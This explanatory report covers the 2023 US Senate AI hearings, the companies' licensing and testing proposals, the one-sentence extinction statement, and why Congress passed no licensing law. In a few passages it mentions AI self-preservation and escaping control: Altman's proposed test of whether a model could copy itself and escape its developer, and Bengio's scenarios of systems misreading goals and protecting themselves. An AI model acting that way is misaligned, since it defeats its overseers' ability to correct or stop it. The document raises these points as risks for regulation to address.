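# AI Executives' 2023 Calls for Licensing and Warnings of Extinction, and Why No US Law Followed

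## What happened in May 2023, and what would have counted as a law?

In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies warned that their technology could do enormous harm, and one of them asked the US Senate to require a federal license for the most powerful AI systems. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring companies to get permission or pass a government safety review before building or releasing an advanced AI model.

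The main events took about six months:

- November 30, 2022: OpenAI, a San Francisco company founded in 2015, releases ChatGPT, a free chatbot that answers questions in fluent prose. Microsoft has put billions of dollars into the company.
- March 14, 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a stronger model. A group of AI experts responds with an open letter asking companies to stop developing more powerful models for six months.
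- Early May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other technology executives visit the White House as public worry about AI grows.
- May 16, 2023: Altman testifies before a Senate subcommittee and proposes licensing.
- May 30, 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, publishes a one-sentence statement that names extinction as a risk of AI.

The May 16 session was titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Its three witnesses were Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the extinction statement (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*), including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (IT Brew, 2023).

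Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. In *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, O'Brien (2023) reported that Blumenthal thought companies should have to test their systems and disclose known risks before releasing them. Hawley called the hearing a "critical first step". A month later, Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority, said the government must act quickly to regulate AI developers, according to Jalonick (2023), in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a 'moment of revolution'*. Regulation therefore had supporters in both parties, including Schumer, who had more say than anyone else over the Senate's schedule. But on the day of the hearing, O'Brien saw no immediate sign that Congress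 would write sweeping new rules.

### Frontier models and the ways to regulate them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and few companies can afford to train one. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until it fits a huge body of data. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models.

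That makes the term awkward to put in a law, and people drafting rules have often used a compute threshold instead, an amount of calculation used in training above which a rule applies. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, the threshold was reportedly higher than any model in use had needed when Biden signed the order, with GPT-4 just under it. By May 2025, the study notes, one model, xAI's Grok-3, had passed the threshold, and numerous others had passed a tenth of it. A compute threshold gives companies a clear line, but a fixed number covers more models as computing gets cheaper, and it measures the calculation used to train a model rather than how dangerous the model is.

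A law can regulate the models it covers in very different ways. A useful way to tell the options apart is to imagine that a company has just finished a model and the government does nothing.

Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority permits it, and the authority can later withdraw that permission. A license can be required for releasing a model or, earlier, for training it. Registration requires a company to tell the government what it is doing, but the company can carry on without waiting for a reply. Biden's order was of this type, requiring developers of certain large models to report on their training and testing.

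A testing duty, usually called pre-deployment evaluation, requires a company to check its model for dangers before release, such as whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. The duty is close to a license if the law lets an official block a model that does badly; otherwise, the company itself judges whether the results are good enough. Liability determines who pays after something has gone wrong, and it changes companies' behavior beforehand only to the extent that they fear having to pay.

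Actual proposals mix these approaches. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined testing with liability. It would have made developers test the largest models before release and let the state's attorney general sue over specified severe harms. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026, relies on disclosure. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties as risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Another House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a model. This is closer to licensing, but it would not by itself require anyone to get permission before releasing a model.

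### Why only a statute counts

A bill becomes a federal statute when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. Altman's proposal needed a statute because federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and in 2023 no agency had a general power to decide which AI models could come to market. A statute also stays in force after the people who made it leave office, because only another statute can repeal it.

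The government has other ways to act, and since 2023 it has used most of them. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It has to rest on existing law, so Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which concerns industry and national defense. Just Security's *House Meeting on White House AI Overreach Highlights Congressional Inaction* describes a March 2024 House hearing at which Republicans attacked the order as executive overreach. Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, replied that when one branch fails to act, it leaves a vacuum for the others. The order's weakness showed when Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, ending the reporting duty it had imposed.

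Agencies can also apply the powers they already have. In April 2023, before Altman testified, officials from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department and two other agencies announced that their existing authority covered automated systems. The FTC, for example, accused the drugstore chain Rite Aid of unfairly using facial recognition to watch its customers, and in a settlement Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology. But the case concerned one company's use of a tool, and the FTC brought it after that use had begun.

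State laws are binding and carry penalties, and California and Colorado both passed AI laws in 2024. But those laws don't explain why Congress did not act. Congress can also override state laws, which is called preemption. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

Voluntary commitments are a company's public promises. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) records that the Biden administration secured a set of these on AI risk in July 2023. Such promises create no new legal duty to the government, and neither does informal cooperation. Hawley said in September 2026 that he was glad the administration was already doing some informal testing of advanced AI, but that he wanted a law "so we know that it's going to be done going forward".

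### The route a bill has to take

The steps below follow the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber normally refers it to the committee that handles the subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, so a bill's progress depends heavily on whether the chair chooses to take it up. The committee may then hold a hearing but doesn't have to. The session of May 16, 2023 was a hearing on a subject, with no licensing bill before it. Blumenthal's panel, a subcommittee, could not have sent such a bill to the Senate by itself, because only full committees can do that.

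The most important committee step is the markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it forward. A bill that gets through goes on a calendar, a list of bills that the whole chamber may debate but doesn't have to. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide what reaches the floor. They bring up most bills under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. For most other bills, the House first adopts a special set of rules for the debate, and then a simple majority can pass the bill.

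The Senate is harder. Its rules give a simple majority no way to end debate on a bill, so a determined minority can keep a final vote from happening, which is the filibuster. There are two ways round it:

- Unanimous consent. The Senate can take up or pass a bill quickly if nobody objects. One senator's objection is enough to stop this.
- Cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion to limit debate, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and the motion needs three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote, which needs only a simple majority.

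Senators can usually debate whether to take up a bill, so its supporters may need 60 votes twice, first to take it up and again to bring it to a final vote. In May 2023 the Democrats had 51 seats, counting the independents who sided with them. Even if all 51 had backed a licensing bill, it would still have needed nine Republican votes in the Senate and a majority in the Republican-controlled House.

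Both chambers must agree to the same text. Often the second accepts what the first has passed. Otherwise they trade amendments or appoint a joint committee to work out a compromise. The bill then goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so Congress normally has to consider the president's view well before this stage. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI bill in the Congress elected in November 2026 will have to survive the veto of an administration that wants only light regulation.

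A bill must also become law during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, or it expires. Proposals from 2023 that had not passed expired in January 2025, and bills still pending in December 2026 will expire in January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce an expired bill, but it has to go through the whole process again.

### What "no law" means

No federal statute requires permission or a safety review before a company trains or releases a frontier model. The Congressional Research Service found in June 2025 that Congress had enacted no broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI, and no prohibitions on it. The following year brought more proposals but little change in the outcome. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), no AI safety bill had nearly enough support to pass in September 2026. That December, after Democrats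 had won both chambers for the coming Congress, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) still treated a federal standard as a possible result of the elections.

This claim is narrower than the common one that Congress has passed no AI laws, which Just Security made in the spring of 2024. That broader claim is not quite right. The Congressional Research Service counted hundreds of bills mentioning artificial intelligence since 2017, of which fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense legislation. Arguably the broadest, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, set up a White House office, an interagency committee and an advisory committee, and directed science agencies to support research. Laws like these govern how the government studies, funds and uses AI, but set no requirements for private developers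 to meet before a release.

AI companies are subject to other laws even without a licensing statute. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still illegal. The FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, and people injured by a defective product can sue its maker, mostly under state law, although courts are still working out how far those rules apply to software. Some uses need approval in advance. For example, a company that sells AI software as a medical device may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. That requirement follows from the medical use and does not apply to a general-purpose model as such.

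Trump drew on this body of law in September 2026 when he dismissed calls for new rules. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote, in a post that Roll Call quoted. He was right that the government has such powers, but most of them apply after someone has lied, broken a rule or been hurt. No federal statute requires a company to get the government's approval before it trains the largest model it can afford and releases it to the public.

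## What did the executives ask senators for?

Sam Altman set out his proposal most fully when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses on May 16 what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". Kennedy wanted two or three rules in plain English. He also asked them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop Congress from regulating it badly, and that some people in the field might use it, deliberately or by accident, to kill everyone. Altman's answer, in Hendrix's transcript, had three parts:

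- A licensing agency. A new agency would license any project above a certain level of capability, make sure that it complied with safety standards, and have the power to take the license away.
- Safety tests. A model would have to pass specific tests for dangerous abilities before its release. Altman's example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
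- Independent audits. Outside experts, and not only the company or the agency, would check whether the model met the standards.

The parts depend on each other. An agency can't sensibly refuse a license without a standard to judge the model against, and it would be unwise to take the applicant's word that the model meets that standard.

### Which models would need a license?

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any such law would have to define what it covered. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest rule to write, although the number would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested a model that can manipulate people's behavior or beliefs, and one that can help create new biological agents.

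The first example is very broad. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had said that one of his greatest concerns was models' ability to persuade people and spread disinformation, with an election due the following year. Yet he told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any mental task, and not for what models could do at the time. He wasn't sure how far away AGI was. Congress could therefore have followed his advice without requiring a license for GPT-4. He also left open how anyone would decide that a later model needed one.

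Altman was clearer that the strictest rules should apply to OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead. Smaller companies, individual researchers and open-source projects, which publish their software for others to use and change, would face lighter rules. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said that rules might slow American companies enough for China to move ahead, and that they might impose costs that OpenAI could afford but a startup could not.

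He did not support the six-month pause that the March 2023 open letter had called for. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, and had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months. He wanted audits and safety standards, rather than a fixed period, to determine when a company should stop.

### The written request was weaker

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked for less than he did in the hearing room. He said the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", together with incentives to comply. Because he wrote "or", Congress could have granted this request by requiring only registration, without giving anyone the power to stop a model.

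The written text also does not propose a new agency or a power to revoke licenses. Altman suggested that the government bring together experts and organizations to develop and update the safety standards. He called more firmly for testing inside and outside the company before release, and for publishing the results.

Other people at the hearing raised the more demanding parts first. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, asked which existing agency could handle AI, and Gary Marcus replied that the country probably needed a new cabinet-level organization. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the committee's senior Republican, then asked Altman whether companies should need a license and whether an agency should oversee them. Altman said yes to both, and he agreed again when Graham proposed that the agency be able to take the license away.

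By the time Kennedy asked for a plan, Altman had already heard and accepted everything he would put in its first point. He may have favored all of it beforehand, and he told Graham that OpenAI had been calling for licensing. But he endorsed a powerful new agency only after senators suggested it, and by 2025 he was arguing before the Senate against mandatory approval.

### IBM's alternative, and Marcus's

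Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, an approach she called "precision regulation". The law would define high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For riskier uses, companies would also have to assess how their systems might affect the public, including through bias, and attest that they had done so. A company that used a model to screen job applicants would therefore have more duties than one that used the same model to write jokes.

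Hirono doubted that Montgomery's approach could work for a general-purpose model, because the same tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud. The approach is fairly easy to apply to a bank or an employer that has chosen one use, but it offers much less guidance on what a developer should do before releasing a model that millions of people will use in ways the developer can't list.

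When Graham pressed IBM's witness on whether there should be an agency, she said, "I don't think so." She said some tools might need a license, answering "potentially, yes." She later softened on the agency too. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized body, and she replied, "Oh, absolutely." When he asked her to confirm that Congress should work on one, she said yes, but she spoke of giving the government the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI and did not mention a new agency. IBM did not rule out licenses or an agency, but it did not ask for either.

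Marcus, who had founded AI companies but was testifying as a scientist, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for drugs. A developer would have to persuade outside scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it widely. An agency would then monitor the product and could recall it. He also asked for funding for research on making AI more trustworthy.

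His main worry was how many people a product reached. He argued that releasing a product to one million or ten million people might expose problems before a hundred million were using it. A rule based on that idea could have applied to popular chatbots in 2023, which Altman's licensing plan would not have covered.

Marcus wanted international institutions as well. He suggested one modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but focused on AI safety. He had also proposed an international agency for AI, and thought companies might support one because training a separate model to suit each country's rules would be very expensive. Altman agreed that the rules needed global reach and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because of the AI chip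 supply chain and US power over the leading companies.

### What the senators made of it

Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He welcomed the request but doubted that lawmakers could respond quickly or with enough expertise, and he said the Senate's purpose was to slow things down.

Graham had fewer doubts. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission, which also governs the construction, and he wanted the same for AI. He added that the arrangement would never be quite right unless it addressed China. Kennedy called Marcus's safety review "a good one" but said he wasn't sure he agreed with it.

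Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, distrusted the idea of an agency. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He preferred that Congress give anyone harmed by generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, a federal right to sue the company.

Altman thought that people could already sue under existing laws, but he supported clearer ones. Marcus objected that a case can take a decade and that the law has gaps, for instance when someone spreads misinformation on a huge scale. When Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts were slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways he did. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit would influence companies long before a court reached a verdict.

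Several senators also brought up Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Altman said that OpenAI was not claiming the law's protection and that AI needed a new approach, but he did not say what that should be. Montgomery said IBM wanted companies to qualify for legal protection only if they had taken reasonable care.

Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He said there were five failures of government regulation for every success. He also knew of many industries that claimed to support rules but opposed every actual one, though he thought the willingness this time was "genuine and authentic".

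Hawley and Blumenthal worried about different failures. Blumenthal feared an agency too weak to control the companies, which Congress could help prevent with a large budget and good salaries. Hawley feared an agency that would end up working for the companies. A bigger budget would not remove that danger and might even give the companies more reason to capture the agency.

### Anthropic asked for tests

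By the time the subcommittee met again on July 25, Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency. He listed licensing for companies engaged in high-risk AI development among the ideas he thought were gaining support in both parties. But the one executive on the panel, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, did not ask for licensing.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) recommended a "testing and auditing regime". Developers would test new models at regular points during training and again before release, and the law would require models to meet certain standards before deployment. The regime would prioritize threats to national security, especially biological weapons. In a six-month study, Anthropic and biosecurity experts had found that existing models could supply some of the difficult steps in causing biological harm, though incompletely and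 unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all the missing steps within two to three years.

He accepted that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". He also acknowledged that little was known about testing, and that developers could not easily find out everything a model might do without first releasing it widely. He wanted Congress to fund research on measurement as well, and told the senators that regulation would amount to a rubber stamp without good measurements.

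He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that works on measurement and technical standards, as the overseer. But in Hendrix's transcript of the July hearing, he says he is "very agnostic" about whether Congress should create a new agency or extend the powers of existing ones. He cared more about timing and wanted the tests in place by 2025 or 2026.

The tests Amodei proposed would in effect have been a license if an official could block a model that failed. He described them as a form of "prior restraint", and he favored a way of recalling models when a test turned out to have been wrong. But he left open who would have the final say. NIST, which he suggested, had no power to keep products off the market, so Congress would have had to give it that power or find another enforcer.

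The two professors on the panel were more direct. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called for licenses with standard duties to assess and reduce harm. He also wanted independent audits, legal liability and a single agency that could adapt as the technology changed. He estimated that the right regulation might make an AI system about a hundred times less likely to escape human control, but stressed that the danger would not fall to zero.

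Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing, a national agency, outside testing and an international body. He also wanted the government to force systems off the market if they broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

This was partly an answer to the resource problem Blumenthal had raised in May. According to figures Russell had seen, about $10 billion a month was going into startups working on AGI, and no agency could match that. But a company might go out of business if it had to withdraw its product until it could show that the fault would never recur, so it would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding its systems. Blumenthal had come to support Hawley's remedy for regulatory capture, the right to sue, and noted for the record that the witnesses were nodding.

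### Microsoft endorsed a license

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for AI legislation that included licensing shortly before the third hearing on September 12. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Brad Smith (2023) said Microsoft supported the framework's "licensing regime under an independent oversight body". In the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), he calls licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not sufficient for every problem.

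Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted the most advanced AI models and the riskiest applications to be licensed before anyone could use them, and he compared this license with a driver's license. In *I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig*, a report on the hearing by the Seattle radio station KUOW, he makes the same point about Boeing, which cannot sell a new plane to an airline until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it. Unlike Altman, he did not limit licensing to a future AGI.

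Microsoft asked for rules on more than AI models. It wanted AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to have "safety brakes", ways to shut the system down if it behaved unexpectedly. These systems would run only in licensed data centers, whose operators could stop them if the first brakes failed. Smith also wanted developers of highly capable models to use licensed cloud providers, and he suggested that providers might have to know who their customers were, as banks do. Microsoft was one of the largest cloud providers, so these rules would apply to its own business as well as its competitors'.

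Smith did not want one agency to do everything. The FDA, for example, would still approve drugs and would need to learn how to assess AI.

William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, whose chips many AI developers use, was much more guarded. He said stricter licensing and certification "could" apply to AI services in high-risk fields where needed, and that lighter rules might be enough for the rest. Licensing services in fields such as medicine would be closer to IBM's approach than to Altman's.

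Dally dismissed uncontrollable AGI as "science fiction". He also told the senators that no nation, and certainly no company, controlled a chokepoint in AI development. Altman and Amodei had both said governments could exert control through the supply of chips. Dally's employer, Nvidia, had a commercial interest in the question, since US export controls already limited its sales to China. If Dally was right, strict American rules might mostly move the work to other countries.

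The third witness, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails skip the question of whether a particular system should exist at all. He considered audits and certifications necessary but said companies tended to turn them into box-checking. He wanted liability for harm, rules on how companies design AI systems, and outright bans on some uses, including emotion recognition and predictive policing.

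Smith readily agreed that this was no time for half measures. Hirono then said she wasn't sure what avoiding them meant for a technology that anyone could use for anything. Smith replied that they would have to define the term, but that everyone could surely agree that half measures were not good enough. A company could endorse strong regulation in this way while committing itself to very little.

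Kennedy, still unpersuaded, said the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked "like somebody designed it on purpose", and he expected small steps. His own small step was a bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that would require companies to tell consumers when AI had generated what they were seeing and who owned the system.

### What the companies proposed outside the hearings

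On May 22, 2023, six days after Altman testified, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, which he wrote with fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They argued that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. This authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their use. They wanted companies and open-source projects below that threshold to work without licenses or audits. The post therefore called for more power over a future technology than Altman had requested in the Senate, and confirmed that he wanted little of it applied to existing products.

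Microsoft followed on May 25 with *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which contained most of what Smith later told the senators. It proposed a new agency and licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them.

Google did not testify at any of the three hearings. It stated its view in June 2023, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that had asked how to hold AI companies accountable. Google opposed a "Department of AI" and wanted NIST to provide central guidance while existing agencies regulated AI in their own fields, such as banking and health care. This position was close to IBM's and directly opposed to Microsoft's.

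The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement on May 30, but their companies asked for three different policies that summer. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted licenses, although they disagreed about how soon models would need them. Anthropic wanted mandatory tests and had no preference about who ran them, while Google and IBM preferred to rely on existing agencies.

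The table compares the requests of the five companies that testified. A dash means the witness's main statement made no proposal on that point.

| Company | License | New agency | Testing | Audit | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for future models above a threshold; "or registration" in writing | Yes, in spoken answers only | Models must pass before release | By independent experts | Clearer laws, no specific plan |
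| IBM | "Potentially", for some tools | No at first, then open to one | Impact assessments for high-risk uses | Companies attest to their own assessments | Reasonable care |
| Anthropic | — | New or existing, if fast | Models must pass before release | Yes, including outside testers | — |
| Microsoft | Yes, for advanced models, high-risk uses and some data centers | Yes | Regular tests of AI in critical infrastructure | Licensed cloud providers prove compliance | A replacement for Section 230 |
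| Nvidia | "Could" apply in high-risk sectors | — | Certification in high-risk sectors | — | Makers, sellers and users answer for their conduct |

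## What did the extinction statement say, and what did it leave out?

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a long letter.

According to its short introduction, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to make it less difficult for people to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. Common knowledge means that people share a belief and know that the others share it. Without it, a researcher who worries in private may say nothing because she thinks she is nearly alone.

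Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that even people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. That describes some signatories, but not Altman, who had told a public Senate hearing two weeks earlier that the technology could go "quite wrong".

### Who signed and who didn't

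The sentence went first to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. It then reached the major laboratories, whose chief executives and some employees signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organizers confirmed signatures by email or through personal contact.

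Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the best-known scientists on the list. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's top prize, for work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. Other signers included Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott; its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz; professors at Chinese universities; and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House of Representatives.

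Some signatories, including the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, had no connection with the AI industry. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, Meyer (2023) asked McKibben whether he might be drawing attention away from the climate. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would deal with one of these problems in time.

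Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, as the press release pointed out. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either. Meta was one of the largest AI developers, so a legislator could not take the statement as the view of the whole industry. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later said he signed partly because of people like LeCun. He wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk, though he would have liked the statement to include another sentence about AI's benefits.

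### A priority without a policy

The wording commits a signatory to very little. "Mitigating" a risk means reducing it by any amount. Calling this a "global priority" doesn't assign the job to any particular government. "Alongside" puts AI in the same group as pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't imply that it is equally likely to kill people. The press release had a stronger headline, which put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", but the signatories had signed only the one-sentence statement.

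The statement also gives no probability or date. Experts disagreed widely on both, and people could sign whether they thought the risk was low or high. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but the average was 16.2% because some researchers gave much higher figures.

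The sentence also doesn't explain how AI might kill everyone. Bengio described several possibilities to the German broadcaster DW, which reported them in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. He thought an AI might misread a badly specified goal, or pursue a human's goal through intermediate steps that do too much damage. Later, AI systems might come under a kind of evolutionary pressure to protect themselves. People might also ask an AI to do harm, and some had already asked ChatGPT for a plan for world domination.

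These dangers call for different laws. Restricting who can use a powerful model may help against malicious users, but it doesn't stop a model from pursuing the wrong goal when a well-meaning person uses it. The statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't show which laws are needed, since governments prepare for pandemics with disease monitoring and vaccines and try to prevent nuclear war with deterrence and treaties.

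To turn the statement into a bill, a member of Congress would have had to decide which models it covered, what their developers had to do, who would check, and what would happen to a company that refused. The signatories disagreed about all of this. Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell had all signed, and at the July hearing each gave the senators a different plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thought AI would almost certainly kill everyone, went much further than any of them and wanted governments to ban frontier development. He signed the statement too, after declining to sign the pause letter in March, according to a blog post also called *Statement on AI Risk* (2023).

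### The March letter had demands

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits and certification, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Altman's testimony seven weeks later included some of these ideas.

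Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) partly conceded this point by addressing what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant and suggesting a compute threshold.

Hassabis objected on more basic grounds, saying that a pause would bind only the people who had signed, that China would have to join, and that nobody could monitor it. Chips would meanwhile keep improving, so a long moratorium might end with many more people able to build dangerous systems. On the worry about rivals, the Institute replied that only a few developers were at the frontier and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. That answers the fear of losing a lead but doesn't explain how anyone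 would have checked that the leading developers had stopped.

Someone shared the letter on social media before its release, and people added false names. Some real signatories later qualified their support. The Center for AI Safety was less likely to have either problem, because it confirmed its signatures and its statement was only one sentence long, leaving less to disagree with.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the March letter, but the companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organized it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected it to stop them, because executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". A specific demand had failed too. But it was aimed mainly at companies, so its failure is weak evidence of how Congress would have treated a precise request for a law.

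### Was it a mistake to ask for nothing?

Hendrycks left policy out on purpose. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and he told Meyer that readers of a longer statement might miss its main point or object to small details. He hoped the sentence would lead people to think about policies afterwards.

He was probably right that fewer people would have signed a statement that made demands. Google opposed a "Department of AI" within weeks, so Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory, would have had difficulty signing a call for one. Yudkowsky might have found the same proposal far too weak. The statement made news because its signatories were so varied. IT Brew reported that Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called it "without precedent" for technology entrepreneurs to tell the public that their own work could wipe out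 humanity.

Meyer thought the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for executives such as Altman, because it left their future options open. The statement contained no promises, so a company could train a larger model the next day, or lobby against every AI bill in Congress, without contradicting it. At worst, critics could quote it back at an executive who had signed it. People also disputed whether the executives had signed out of real concern, to make their products sound powerful, or to invite rules that would hold back smaller rivals.

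The statement's lack of a policy demand is a weak explanation for the missing law. Altman had proposed a licensing agency two weeks before the statement, and Microsoft had published its own plan five days before. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organization, published an open letter on AI licensing that proposed three concrete US policies. Legislators therefore had proposals to choose from, though the statement did not help them choose.

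### The objection about present harms

Other critics thought the statement drew attention to the wrong dangers. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wrote that people should worry about the harm corporations were already doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* listed critics' concerns, including biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and the resources AI consumes. An analysis by the Tow Center, which studies journalism, found that news coverage gave too much attention to existential risk compared with problems such as inequality.

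Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once. He named bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as urgent problems, and said in the press release that governments had to confront the risk to human existence while dealing with immediate risks.

His answer works better for society as a whole than for a Senate committee, which has limited hearing time and staff. Still, there is little sign that extinction crowded out other concerns at the July hearing. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal said the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs", and his first question to the witnesses was about the 2024 election. Hawley's priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security. The subcommittee discussed present and future harms together, which may have made it harder to settle on one bill.

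### Attention in Washington and abroad

Blumenthal also told the July witnesses that many more experts than the three of them had warned of extinction. He may have had the statement in mind, but he didn't name it. He said people in Connecticut were worried about cloned voices and the science-fiction image of a machine out of control. Congress had been hearing such fears since before May 30, so the statement did not start the discussion there.

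White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre responded to the statement by saying that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities, but she did not announce a bill. When a reporter asked her earlier about the March letter, she would not say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate AI, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

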